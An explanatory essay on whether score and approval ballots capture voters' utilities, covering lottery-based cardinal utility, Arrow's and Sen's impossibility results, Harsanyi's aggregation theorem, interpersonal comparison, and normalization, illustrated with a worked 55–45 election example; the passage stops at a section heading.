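# Score and approval voting: do ratings record voters' utilities, and what is lost?

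## What the ballots ask and what utility means

In score voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. It is also called range voting or evaluative voting. Approval voting is score voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. Voters mark every candidate they approve of. On a ranked ballot, voters put the candidates in order but cannot show how much they prefer one to another.

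Supporters of score and approval voting think it matters how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, which a ranking doesn't record. Suppose one voter adores her first choice and can barely stand her second, while her neighbour ranks the two in the same order but would be almost as happy with either. They could give the candidates different scores even though their rankings are identical. Many supporters also treat a score as a rough report of the voter's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for that voter. If so, the candidate with the highest total is, roughly, the one whose victory does the most good. Critics answer that one person's 7 has no fixed relation to another person's 7, and that voters who want to win will exaggerate. Much of the disagreement depends on what "utility" means, since decision theorists use the word more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

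### The ballots and their counts

Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, gave an early and influential analysis of the two-score method. Voters may give one vote each to as many candidates as they wish, without ranking them, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Brams and Fishburn compared this with plurality voting, in which each voter picks one candidate. One of their examples was the 1970 race for a New York seat in the US Senate. James Buckley, the conservative, won with 39 percent. Two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, divided the other 61 percent, 37 to 24, and a majority almost surely preferred either of them to Buckley. Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate that under approval voting Goodell, who came last, would have won with about 59 percent against about 55 percent for each of his rivals, because supporters of both rivals would have voted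 for him too. The estimate is hypothetical, but it shows how much a change of ballot might alter the result while every voter's opinion stays the same.

Ballots also differ in how many distinct choices they give a voter. With m candidates, there are 2^m ways to fill in an approval ballot. Approving everybody has the same effect as approving nobody, so 2^m − 1 ballots differ in effect, or seven when there are three candidates. With three candidates, a plurality voter has four choices (three names and abstention), and a ranked ballot without ties allows six. Scoring three candidates from 0 to 10 allows 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 ballots, but adding the same number of points to all three scores changes nobody's lead, so only 331 differ in effect. Having more possible ballots lets voters convey more information, but it doesn't establish whether they use them to report how much they care.

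Ranked ballots can be counted in several ways, and Pacuit's *Voting Methods*, an encyclopedia article on the theory of elections, describes the main ones. Under the Hare rule, which Americans call instant-runoff or ranked-choice voting, officials repeatedly remove the candidate with the fewest first places and transfer those ballots to the next remaining candidate listed on each. The Borda count gives a fixed number of points for each place on the ballot. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second earns one, and last earns none. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proposed looking for a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival in one-on-one comparisons. This candidate, called the Condorcet winner, does not always exist.

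These counts can pick different winners from the same rankings. In an example from *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates. One candidate has the most first places, with eight, though the other 13 voters all rank that candidate last. A second, the Condorcet winner, beats every rival head to head, the closest by 11 to 10. A third has the highest Borda total, with 44 points to the Condorcet winner's 38. Choosing a voting rule therefore involves more than choosing between rankings and ratings.

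The Borda count resembles score voting in that officials add up points, but its rules fix the gaps between candidates' points. In a three-candidate race, a voter's second choice earns one point whether the voter thinks that candidate nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. On a score ballot the voter sets the gaps, and the defence of score voting assumes that the voter has something definite to base them on.

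### From an order to a utility

An ordinal preference is the order in which a voter ranks the candidates, without any measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to another. Theorists usually assume that this order is complete (the voter either prefers one of any two candidates or ranks them equally) and transitive (a voter who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). Brams and Fishburn proved their results about approval voting using only assumptions of this sort about order.

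Giving higher numbers to the options a voter likes better represents the voter's order of preference. Any other numbers that rise in the same order represent it equally well, so arithmetic with them is worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of options, one with ordinal numbers 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of all four options but raises the second pair's average to 5, which puts it ahead. Score voting adds up scores, so it requires numbers that represent more than an order.

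Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to get them, by asking what risks a person would accept. Take a voter who thinks A the worst of three candidates, C the best, and B somewhere between. Offer her a choice: B takes office for certain, or a lottery elects C with probability p and A otherwise. If p is 99 percent she will probably take the lottery, and if p is 1 percent she will probably take B. Somewhere between lies a probability at which she does not mind which she gets. Suppose it is 60 percent. Then B stands 0.6 of the way from A to C. With A at 0 and C at 1, the arithmetic is:

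u(B) = 0.6 × u(C) + 0.4 × u(A) = 0.6

If she had required a 95 percent chance of C, B would be almost as good as C to her. If she had accepted a 5 percent chance, B would be barely better than A. The method turns the vague idea of strength of preference into something that a choice could in principle reveal.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries as well as to candidates. The third, continuity, requires that a tipping point like the 60 percent above always exist. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third outcome not reverse a person's preference between them. A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities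 weighted by their probabilities. Many people violate independence in the Allais paradox, a well-known set of choices between gambles, so even at this first step a voter's utility is partly an idealization.

The resulting number describes a voter's choices among lotteries and does not measure her happiness, though people often read more into it. If she cares about strangers or about the law, those concerns affect her choices and so become part of her utility, along with her own interests. Her attitude to risk does too. If she hates gambling with elections, she will require a better chance of C before giving up a certain B, which raises B's utility.

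The lotteries also don't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is. If u describes a voter's choices, so does v = a × u + b for any b and any positive a. The expected value of v for a lottery is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so whichever lottery has the higher expected value under u also has it under v. The voter above could have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for A, B and C, or 0, 60 and 100, or 1, 4 and 6, since all three sets describe the same choices. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different zero points and degrees of different sizes.

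What survives every such change is the relative position of B:

(u(B) − u(A)) / (u(C) − u(A)) = 0.6

The sets above give 0.6/1, 60/100 and 3/5, which are all equal. So the lotteries reveal something that a ranking leaves out, and supporters of score voting are right to insist on it. But the lotteries don't show that C is worth 100 of anything, that a utility of zero means the voter feels neutral about a candidate, or how this voter's unit compares with anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can make the same choices even though one loves the best option and the other considers it merely the least bad.

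### An argument in 2015

A 2015 exchange on the web page of David Eppstein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, illustrates how people think about these questions. It grew out of a discussion of majority judgment, a method from the French researchers Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki in which voters give each candidate a grade from a shared vocabulary and the highest median grade wins. The discussion included the familiar complaint that score voting gives more weight to people who exaggerate their scores and less to people who report their beliefs fairly. An advocate of score voting replied at length.

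The advocate's case ran as follows. Utilities cannot be merely ordinal, because choices between gambles show how strong preferences are. A group's preference between X and Y should depend only on what its members think of X and Y, whatever other candidates happen to be running. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no rule that works from rankings alone can meet this condition along with a few others that look just as mild. Therefore the right standard for a group must use the utilities themselves, and the best outcome is the one with the highest total. Score ballots approximate that total. They do so imperfectly, and the advocate listed four causes of loss:

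- normalization, when voters rescale their utilities so that the worst candidate gets the bottom score and the best gets the top
- voter ignorance, including a voter's uncertainty about whether a candidate deserves a 3 or a 4
- rounding to the scores on the ballot
- tactical behaviour

On this view, a score is an imprecise record of a utility, and a simulation can measure the effect of the imprecision. The simulation creates voters with known utilities, has them fill in ballots with all four defects, and compares the candidate they elect with the one who would have given them the highest total utility. Advocates call the average shortfall in total utility Bayesian regret.

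The sceptics first questioned whether social utility was a sound standard. One contributor asked whether there is "a single compelling model of social utility". Another objected that an average can favour an outcome that makes one person ecstatic and everybody else miserable. The advocate accepted that this might sound repugnant but maintained that every alternative leads to a contradiction. The sceptics wanted a philosophical argument for that and would not accept tables of randomly generated numbers instead.

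They also questioned Arrow's condition. *Star Wars* came out after nominations had closed for the 1977 Hugo Awards, the science-fiction prizes, and voters seem to have marked down the films that were on the ballot. The advocate replied that the voters' opinions of those films had really changed, so the condition did not apply. That reply is logically correct, but it implies that people's judgments of one option can change when they encounter another, which makes it somewhat harder to read a stable utility off a ballot.

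The most technical objection concerned differences too small to notice. A voter may be unable to tell X from Y, or Y from Z, and still clearly prefer X to Z. Her indifference is then not transitive, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The advocate answered that perceptibility is irrelevant because a simulation starts from utilities that the programmer invents and knows exactly. This answer defends the simulation but does much less to support the claim about real ballots, because a voter's score cannot approximate an exact utility she doesn't have.

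The advocate mainly accused the sceptics of confusing a voting method with the standard for judging it. The distinction is sound, and it applies to the advocate's case too. How to judge an outcome is a question about value, which cannot be settled by looking at ballots. What a ballot records depends on what voters know, how they use the scale, and whether they are trying to describe their opinions or to change the result. *Voting Methods* similarly distinguishes voters who choose the ballot that best reflects their view from voters who choose the ballot they expect to bring the best outcome.

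An answer to one of the two questions doesn't settle the other. Someone could believe that the highest total utility is the right goal and still reject score voting because the ballots record too little of voters' utilities. Balinski and Laraki took nearly the opposite position, keeping the idea that voters should evaluate each candidate but not adding up the evaluations. The advocate's argument about gambles supports the claim that each person's preferences, taken separately, have strengths. Adding utilities across people requires a further assumption about how their units compare, which neither the gambles nor Arrow's theorem provides.

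### The 55–45 example

A small election shows how the standards differ. One hundred voters choose among A, B and C. Each of the 55 voters in the larger bloc has a utility of 10 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. Each of the 45 in the smaller bloc has a utility of 100 for C, 60 for B and 0 for A. A voter in the larger bloc is therefore indifferent between B for certain and an 80 percent chance of A with C otherwise. A voter in the smaller bloc, who has the preferences of the voter described above, is indifferent between B for certain and a 60 percent chance of C with A otherwise.

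The example assumes that these numbers are comparable, so that one unit of utility counts the same whoever has it. Each voter in the smaller bloc then has ten times as much at stake as each voter in the larger one, because the smaller bloc's utilities have a range of 100 and the larger bloc's have a range of 10. The voters' choices among lotteries could not establish this difference, since 0, 6 and 10 would describe the smaller bloc's choices just as well as 0, 60 and 100. Under this assumption, utilities can be added across voters, and a candidate's welfare is the sum of all voters' utilities for that candidate.

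Suppose everyone casts a sincere score ballot from 0 to 10, meaning one that follows the voter's normalized utilities as closely as the scale allows. The larger bloc's utilities already run from 0 to 10, so its members write them down unchanged. The smaller bloc's members give C a 10, B a 6 and A a 0. Both blocs' normalized utilities are whole numbers, so nobody has to round, and we assume nobody is ignorant or tactical.

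| Candidate | Utility, each of 55 | Utility, each of 45 | Raw welfare | Score from each of 55 | Score from each of 45 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 550 | 10 | 0 | 550 |
| B | 8 | 60 | 3,140 | 8 | 6 | 710 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 4,500 | 0 | 10 | 450 |

B's welfare, for instance, is 55 × 8 + 45 × 60 = 3,140, and B's total score is 55 × 8 + 45 × 6 = 710.

On ranked ballots, the larger bloc of these voters would rank the candidates A, B, C and the smaller bloc C, B, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, which makes A the Condorcet winner. The Hare rule and the Borda count also elect A here. Under the Hare rule, A wins without any eliminations because it has a majority of first places, and the Borda totals are 110 for A, 100 for B and 90 for C.

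Each candidate therefore wins by one standard. The majority prefers A, the sincere scores elect B, and C has the highest raw welfare.

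## Whether one voter's points can be compared with another's

C has the highest welfare in the 55–45 example because the example assumes that a unit of utility counts the same in both blocs. Anyone who reads real score totals as a measure of welfare needs a similar assumption. The full argument that the score winner does the voters the most good has four premises:

1. Each voter has cardinal utilities, meaning that the sizes of the gaps between candidates matter as well as their order.
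2. The size of one voter's gap has a definite relation to the size of another's.
3. Voters report these utilities on their ballots.
4. The best candidate is the one whose utilities add up to the most.

*The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (Hillinger, 2005) makes the third premise an explicit condition. Hillinger, a Munich economist who favours a ballot with scores of −1, 0 and 1, argues that adding up scores is the right way to vote if scores are utilities and the right goal is the highest total utility. His conclusion follows from these premises, but each premise has had serious critics.

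### Whether lotteries are relevant

The best evidence for cardinal utilities comes from choices among lotteries. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who proved the impossibility theorem, considered this evidence in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values* but dismissed it. According to Hillinger, Arrow thought a theory of how one person chooses among options with uncertain outcomes was irrelevant to how a society should choose.

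The 55–45 example shows why someone might agree. Suppose the smaller bloc's members liked gambling more, so that each was indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 20 percent chance of C and an 80 percent chance of A. Their sincere score for B would fall from 6 to 2. B's total would drop from 710 to 530, and A would win with 550. This could happen without anyone changing their opinion of how B would govern, and it is hard to see why A should win because C's supporters like gambling more.

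Hillinger points out, however, that elections also involve risk, because voters don't know how a politician will act, what the consequences will be, or how they will feel about them. A voter's attitude to risk may therefore reasonably affect her judgment of a candidate. Hillinger concedes Arrow's point about lotteries but replies that Arrow's own case for using only rankings came from the theory of consumers who choose without risk, which is no closer to voting than lotteries are. This reply weakens the case for rankings, but it doesn't show that voters' attitudes to risk should affect who wins.

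### Comparing gains between people

Even if lotteries are relevant, they leave each voter's unit undetermined. Let k be the smaller bloc's range of utilities divided by the larger bloc's. If the larger bloc's utilities stay at 10, 8 and 0 for A, B and C, the smaller bloc's are 0, 6k and 10k, and the welfare totals are:

- A: 55 × 10 = 550
- B: 55 × 8 + 45 × 6k = 440 + 270k
- C: 45 × 10k = 450k

A has the highest total if k is below about 0.41, B if k is between about 0.41 and 2.44, and C if k is above about 2.44. In the example, k is 10, but the voters' choices among lotteries fit any positive k, so those choices don't determine which candidate would give the voters the most total welfare.

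Lionel Robbins, a British economist, made the best-known case against such comparisons in 1932. In Hillinger's summary, Robbins argued that any policy without unanimous support requires someone to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Robbins considered this weighing a value judgment without a scientific foundation, so an economist who recommends the policy cannot claim the authority of science for it. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal replied that economists should state their value judgments openly and then analyse causes and effects as usual.

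Arrow went further and wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He argued that utility means only what a person's behaviour indicates, and that if one set of utilities explains that behaviour, another set that ranks the options in the same order explains it equally well. Behaviour therefore cannot fix the size of a gap between one person's utilities, let alone compare gaps between two people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), this means nobody can say how much more strongly one person must prefer X to make up for another's preference for Y. Arrow also used a numerical example with three voters to criticize rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

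Choices among gambles fix the relative sizes of one person's gaps in utility between options, which undermines the middle step of Arrow's argument. His conclusion about comparing two people still holds, because the scale factor k remains unknown.

Hillinger replies that Robbins was discussing what economists may recommend, whereas an election collects the voters' own judgments. Hillinger also argues that nobody can avoid comparisons, because any decision short of unanimity creates losers and implies that the gains outweigh the losses. This second argument doesn't show that comparisons are unavoidable, because someone may think that 55 voters are entitled to outvote 45 without believing that the 55 gain more than the 45 lose.

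Whether two voters can be compared depends on what is being compared, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* considers several possibilities. If welfare is pleasure, comparisons are hard to justify because each person experiences only their own. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, one could treat everybody as equally well off when they get what they most want. Someone content with cheap food would then count as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, provided each gets the food they want. Comparisons of resources, or of what people are able to do, are easier to justify, but a score ballot doesn't collect that information.

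Exact comparisons may not be necessary. Pivato showed in *Statistical utilitarianism* (2013) that in a large population with certain statistical regularities, very noisy information about utilities and how they compare between voters can often identify the best candidate or one nearly as good. Errors in people's units tend to cancel if they are unrelated to whom people support. They would not cancel in the 55–45 example, because every voter with high stakes is on the same side.

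### Cardinal utilities do not escape Arrow's theorem

Advocates of score voting often present cardinal utility as the way out of Arrow's theorem. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, proved in 1970 that it isn't enough. Sen considered rules that turn voters' utilities into a ranking of the candidates, and adapted Arrow's conditions to them:

- The rule works for every possible combination of utilities.
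- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everybody prefers X to Y, the rule ranks X above Y.
- The ranking of X and Y depends only on voters' utilities for X and Y. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

To these Sen added a requirement about information. If two sets of utilities differ only in ways that carry no meaning, the rule must give both the same ranking. When utilities are cardinal but not comparable, anyone may replace each voter's utilities uᵢ with

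vᵢ = aᵢ × uᵢ + bᵢ

where each voter has a separate positive aᵢ and a separate bᵢ. Sen showed that with three or more candidates, no rule then satisfies all the conditions.

Independence means the rule can use only voters' utilities for X and Y when it ranks those two. But choosing aᵢ and bᵢ can turn any voter's two utilities into any other two numbers in the same order, so a gap of 2 can become a gap of 200 or 0.02. The only information left is which candidate each voter prefers, so the rule can use only rankings and Arrow's theorem applies. In the example, the smaller bloc places B 0.6 of the way from A to C, but a rule cannot use this when ranking A and B because it depends on C.

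Comparable units do remove the obstacle. Suppose every voter must have the same a, although each may still have a separate b. For any two candidates,

Σvᵢ(X) − Σvᵢ(Y) = a × (Σuᵢ(X) − Σuᵢ(Y))

so the candidate with the higher sum stays ahead, and adding utilities meets all of the conditions above. Notice that the separate b's cancel. A welfare total requires comparisons of gains and losses but not of how well off two people are. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that richer information of this general kind offers the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem.

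If levels of welfare are comparable, the conditions can also be met without adding, by choosing the candidate under whom the worst-off person does best. This rule is a simplified version of a principle from the philosopher John Rawls. If the example's raw utilities are comparable levels, the lowest is 0 under A, 8 under B and 0 under C, so this rule chooses B, while the sum chooses C. Both rules use the same numbers, so the case for adding needs some other support.

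### Harsanyi's case for adding

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, tried to provide that support with two theorems. The more famous one, from 1955, is the aggregation theorem. It has three assumptions:

1. Every person's preferences among lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so each person i has a utility function uᵢ.
2. An observer who judges on behalf of society also has preferences among lotteries that meet these conditions, so the observer has a utility function W.
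3. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

Harsanyi's conclusion is that the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant c that makes no difference to any choice:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

All the weights are positive. The third assumption means that W can depend only on the individuals' utilities. Expected utility also requires that, for W and every uᵢ, the utility of a half-and-half lottery is the average of the two outcomes' utilities. Only a weighted sum has both properties.

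In the 55–45 example, both blocs prefer B to a coin toss between A and C. The larger bloc's utilities are 8 for B and 5 for the toss, and the smaller bloc's are 60 and 50. The observer must agree, so B cannot come last, and no value of k in the totals above puts it there. But Harsanyi's assumptions go no further, because they don't fix the weights. Doubling one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves W unchanged, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a k of 10 to a k of 1.

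Harsanyi's earlier theorem, from 1953, does produce equal weights. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If the observer maximizes expected utility, they will choose the outcome with the highest average utility. But the observer must already be able to compare life as one person under A with life as another person under C. Harsanyi assumes this comparison as part of the observer's preferences and doesn't derive it from the voters' choices.

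Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but objected to his interpretation of it. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen thought that the first of the two theorems was about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense". The theorems concern numbers that describe choices among lotteries, and those numbers need not measure how well people's lives go. The economist John Weymark later developed the objection. On this view, Harsanyi found a convenient way to represent the observer's preferences, and its being a sum has no moral significance in itself.

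Suppose a voter in the smaller bloc would have a well-being of 0 under A, 36 under B and 100 under C, and is cautious, so she chooses the lottery with the highest average square root of well-being. The square roots are 0, 6 and 10, so she makes the choices described in the example, which put B 0.6 of the way from A to C, although B gives her only 0.36 of the possible gain in well-being. An observer who adds up utilities like hers is adding up square roots of well-being. Someone could avoid the problem by defining welfare as whatever number describes a person's choices among lotteries, but would then have to explain why the sum of those numbers matters.

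### Points as equal votes

A defender of score voting can justify treating voters' scores as equal without claiming that they measure welfare. In *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting*, Hillinger (2004) stressed that all voters use the same scale with the same top and bottom, which gives them equal power over the result. One person's 7 then equals another's in the sense that their votes are equal, since election officials count both the same whatever the voters felt when they wrote them.

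Hillinger derives score voting from three conditions. Voters use a common numerical scale, the candidate with the highest sum wins, and voters may give any score to any candidate. To explain the last condition, he compares voting to finding out which sticks in a pile are longer than a metre. Nobody doing that would insist that only one stick could be, yet plurality voting imposes that kind of limit. He observes that people routinely rate things without such limits outside elections. American researchers have asked people to rate politicians on a "temperature scale" from 0 to 100, and a German survey uses a scale from −5 to +5.

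This is a good argument against plurality voting and the Borda count, which add up points but restrict how voters may assign them. It doesn't justify adding points, because one of the three conditions already requires it. The analogy with sticks also has a weakness, because a metre is the same length for everyone who uses it, but voters share no such standard for a score of 7.

Hillinger also imagines selfish delegates who must choose a voting rule before they know which future elections they will face. Each delegate assumes an equal chance of having the preferences on any future ballot, so a candidate's expected utility to the delegate is that candidate's average score, and all the delegates would choose score voting. This argument holds only if the score is the utility. In the 55–45 example, a delegate with an equal chance of being any of the 100 voters would expect a raw utility of 5.5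 from A, 31.4 from B and 45 from C. The delegate would want C to win, but the sincere scores elect B.

Other authors derive score voting from conditions on how officials treat ballots, without mentioning utility at all. Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, considered voters who give each candidate a number from 0 to 1, and started with four conditions:

- Exchanging two voters' ballots changes nothing.
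- A candidate benefits when a voter raises that candidate's number.
- Tiny changes in the numbers do not cause sudden reversals.
- A voter who gives two candidates the same number has no effect on which of them ranks higher, whether she gives both a 0.9 or both a 0.1.

Macé proved that, with at least three voters, the only rules that qualify are those that convert each number into a value, in the same way for every voter, and add the values. The values could still be, for instance, the squares of the numbers. Two more conditions rule out everything except adding the numbers themselves. A tie must remain a tie if all the numbers shrink by the same factor, and also if every number x becomes 1 − x. Squares fail the second condition. When squares are added, a candidate with 0.6 and 0.8 from two voters ties with a candidate who has 0 and 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After the reversal, the first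 candidate has 0.4 and 0.2, whose squares add up to 0.2, and the second has 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 1.

For a scale with a limited number of grades, Macé needed only the condition about raising a candidate's grade and one other, called compensation. If one voter moves a candidate up a step and another moves the same candidate down a step, the candidate's standing must not change. This makes the comparison between voters explicit, because it treats the two steps as equal whether or not they represent equal gains. Someone who thinks the step from 0 to 1 matters more than the step from 9 to 10 will reject the condition.

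Pivato's conditions in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (2014) include that a voting rule treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. They also include reinforcement, which requires that if two separate groups would each elect the same candidate, the groups together must elect that candidate too. If enough copies of one group's ballots join the count, that group must also prevail, and the other ballots can only break ties. Many rules that add points satisfy these conditions. Pivato singled out score voting as the most expressive of those that prevent any single voter from always being able to overturn the result. According to *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, one rule is at least as expressive as another if it allows all of the other's ballots and more, and treats the shared ones identically.

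The scale is limited to prevent such overrides. Without a limit, one voter could write down a million and decide the election. But the limit keeps members of the smaller bloc in the 55–45 example from showing that they have ten times as much at stake. Expressiveness in Pivato's sense also concerns which ballots are available, and voters with many ballots to choose from might still not report their preferences accurately.

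### Grades as a common language

Balinski and Laraki's majority judgment uses words such as "excellent", "good", "acceptable" and "poor" instead of numbers. They held that such grades can form a common language, in which "good" means roughly the same thing to everyone. If so, grades give more information than rankings without requiring anyone to measure how much better one candidate is than another. A voter who grades A good and B acceptable ranks them in the same order as one who grades A good and B poor, but the two voters judge B differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a rule based on median grades can satisfy Arrow's conditions when those conditions are applied to grades.

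This is a weaker requirement than comparable utilities, because voters have to agree on what counts as a good candidate but need not care equally about getting one. In the 55–45 example, the larger bloc might call A excellent and the smaller bloc might call C excellent, and both could be using the word correctly even if one bloc had ten times as much at stake.

Voters do have to share a standard for awarding grades, however. Otherwise, a strict voter's "acceptable" could be higher praise than a generous voter's "good". The philosopher Michael Morreau argued in 2016 that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, a set of grades contains no more information than the corresponding rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Whether real voters differ that much is an empirical question about how they read the labels, and Balinski and Laraki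 never precisely defined their idea of a common language. Their argument for words is still stronger than the equivalent argument for numbers, because people at least learn to use "good" and "poor" by talking to one another.

Arrow came to look more favourably on grades. In an interview with The Center for Election Science, an American group that campaigns for approval voting, he noted that his theorem did not cover ballots on which voters call candidates good or bad. An advocacy page, *Nobelist Ken Arrow now endorses Score Voting*, dates the interview to 6 October 2012 and quotes him as "a little inclined" to think that score systems with "maybe three or four classes" are probably the best, despite his worries about manipulation. He found approval voting "a little too coarse". His view was less firm and less broad than the page's headline suggests. He tentatively recommended a few categories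 because they collect more information than a ranking, and he did not withdraw his objection to adding one person's utility to another's in that remark.

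## What happens when utilities are fitted to a fixed scale

A score ballot has a fixed top and bottom, but a voter's utilities can run over any range, so she has to fit them to the scale before she can write anything down. The usual method is normalization, which on a scale from 0 to 1 gives any candidate c the score

v(c) = (u(c) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

On a ballot from 0 to 10, she multiplies v(c) by 10.

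Normalization gives c's relative position between a voter's worst and best candidates. Her choices among lotteries reveal only these relative positions, so normalization keeps all the information in those choices.

The division erases how much the election matters to the voter. The denominator is the most she could gain from the choice of winner, and after the division that amount is 1 for everybody. A voter whose livelihood depends on the result and a voter who barely cares both end up with a range of 1. The only exception is a completely indifferent voter. Her best and worst candidates are equally good, so the formula would divide by zero. On a real ballot she would give everyone the same score and affect nothing, but even the slightest preference would give her full influence.

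In the 55–45 example, normalization changes the winner from C to B. Electing C instead of B would give each of the 45 voters in the smaller bloc 40 more units of utility and each of the 55 in the larger bloc 8 fewer. The gains total 1,800 and the losses 440, so C provides more welfare. Normalization divides the smaller bloc's utilities by 100 and the larger bloc's by 10. The gains are then 45 × 0.4 = 18 and the losses 55 × 0.8 = 44, so B wins. B provides only about 70 percent of the welfare that C would have provided, even though no voter exaggerated or rounded their ratings.

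### Arrow's example

Arrow called this way of assigning utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" for a different reason. In his example, which Hillinger quotes in full, three voters choose among x, y and z, and all rank z last.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first two voters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third voter | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Each of the first two, once z has withdrawn | 1 | 0 | – |
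| Third voter, once z has withdrawn | 0 | 1 | – |
| **Total, once z has withdrawn** | 2 | 1 | – |

With z in the race, y wins by 2.8 to 2.5. If z withdraws and the voters rescale, x wins by 2 to 1. The result changes because z was the bottom of everyone's scale, although Arrow thought that removing a candidate whom everybody ranks last should make no difference. The gap between x and y grows from 0.1 to 1 for each of the first two voters, but only doubles, from 0.5 to 1, for the third. Whenever only two candidates remain, normalization gives every voter with a preference a 1 and a 0, and score voting becomes an ordinary majority vote.

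The same thing happens in the 55–45 example. B wins when C is running, though C has the lowest total of sincere scores. If C withdraws and both blocs rescale, A beats B by 55 to 45.

Arrow had made the general complaint in a 1950 article, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. He argued that if a candidate dies after voters have handed in their rankings, officials should cross out the name and apply the rule to what is left. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling. He was criticizing points systems like the Borda count. Suppose two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. If the four places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, x wins with 10 points to z's 8. Without y, the places earn 3, 2 and 1 points, and x and z tie with 7, even though every voter ranked y below x.

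Score voting does better on this test, at least if z dies after the vote. Officials cross out z, the other scores stay the same, and y still wins by 2.8 to 2.5. If z dies the day before the vote, the voters rescale their scores and x wins. The result still depends on when z dies, but now because of how people fill in their ballots rather than the counting rule.

Strictly speaking, Arrow's independence condition compares two sets of preferences over the same candidates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It isn't about candidates dying or withdrawing, though scholars disagree about whether Arrow confused the two ideas. Normalized scores violate the condition in this strict sense too. Suppose the first two voters have utilities of 10 for x, 9 for y and 0 for z, and then come to like z exactly as much as y. No voter has changed their mind about x or y, but the first two voters'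 normalized utilities are now 1 for x and 0 for both y and z, so x beats y by 2.5 to 1.

### What could anchor the scale

Hillinger replies to Arrow that voters can measure candidates on a scale that does not depend on who else is running. If y is worth 0.9 to a voter, y is still worth 0.9 to her when z withdraws. He applies the same idea to approval voting, where a voter would approve any candidate above the middle of her own scale, and a withdrawal would not change which of the remaining candidates she approves.

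Hillinger adds that if voters stick to such a scale, the score winner also wins every two-way contest and is therefore the Condorcet winner. This stretches the term, because y would beat x by 2.8 to 2.5 with unchanged scores even though two of the three voters prefer x. Those two voters would each be using only a tenth of the available scale. Hillinger concedes that voters in a two-way contest have a strong incentive to use all of it, but he expects more sincerity when there are many candidates.

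His answer also doesn't settle what the ends of the scale stand for. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, wrote that an instruction to score candidates from 0 to 1 "simply does not make sense" unless voters also learn how to calibrate their scores. They chose each voter's own worst and best candidates as the most natural anchors, but admitted that adding up the resulting scores is "arguably ad hoc". Utilities based on lotteries don't come with a common unit across voters, as dollar valuations would.

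A voter could instead set the ends of the scale at the best and worst candidates she can imagine ever facing. Her scores would then stay the same if a real candidate withdrew. But this applies the same formula to imaginary candidates, so the scores depend on whom each voter imagines. A voter who puts a murderous dictator at 0 will score all the ordinary politicians near the top. Another voter, who puts the worst mayor in living memory at 0, may spread the same politicians over most of the scale, even if the two have equally much at stake.

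Verbal labels are more promising, since they describe each candidate without referring to the others. Hillinger's models include school grades and customer surveys that run from "excellent" (+2) through "satisfactory" (0) to "bad" (−2). A teacher can give a pupil a "good" without considering the rest of the class, and Hillinger remarks that nobody has suggested grading thirty pupils by ranking them from 30 points down to 1. The labels keep the scale fixed only if voters agree on what the words mean, which Balinski and Laraki assumed and Morreau doubted.

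Voters seem to treat even plain numbers partly as labels. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,016 voters at two Strasbourg polling stations during the 2017 French presidential election. Each voter received one of four rating scales at random, including one with the grades 0, 1 and 2 and another with −1, 0 and 1. These two scales are identical to a voter who simply normalizes, because each has a bottom, a middle and a top, and a blank counted as the lowest grade on both. Yet negative grades helped minor candidates and hurt both major candidates and polarizing ones. At least some voters must have read a meaning into the zero or the minus sign. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to anchor a scale, but it also shows that a seemingly trivial choice of numbers can affect the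 result.

### Normalization as equal treatment

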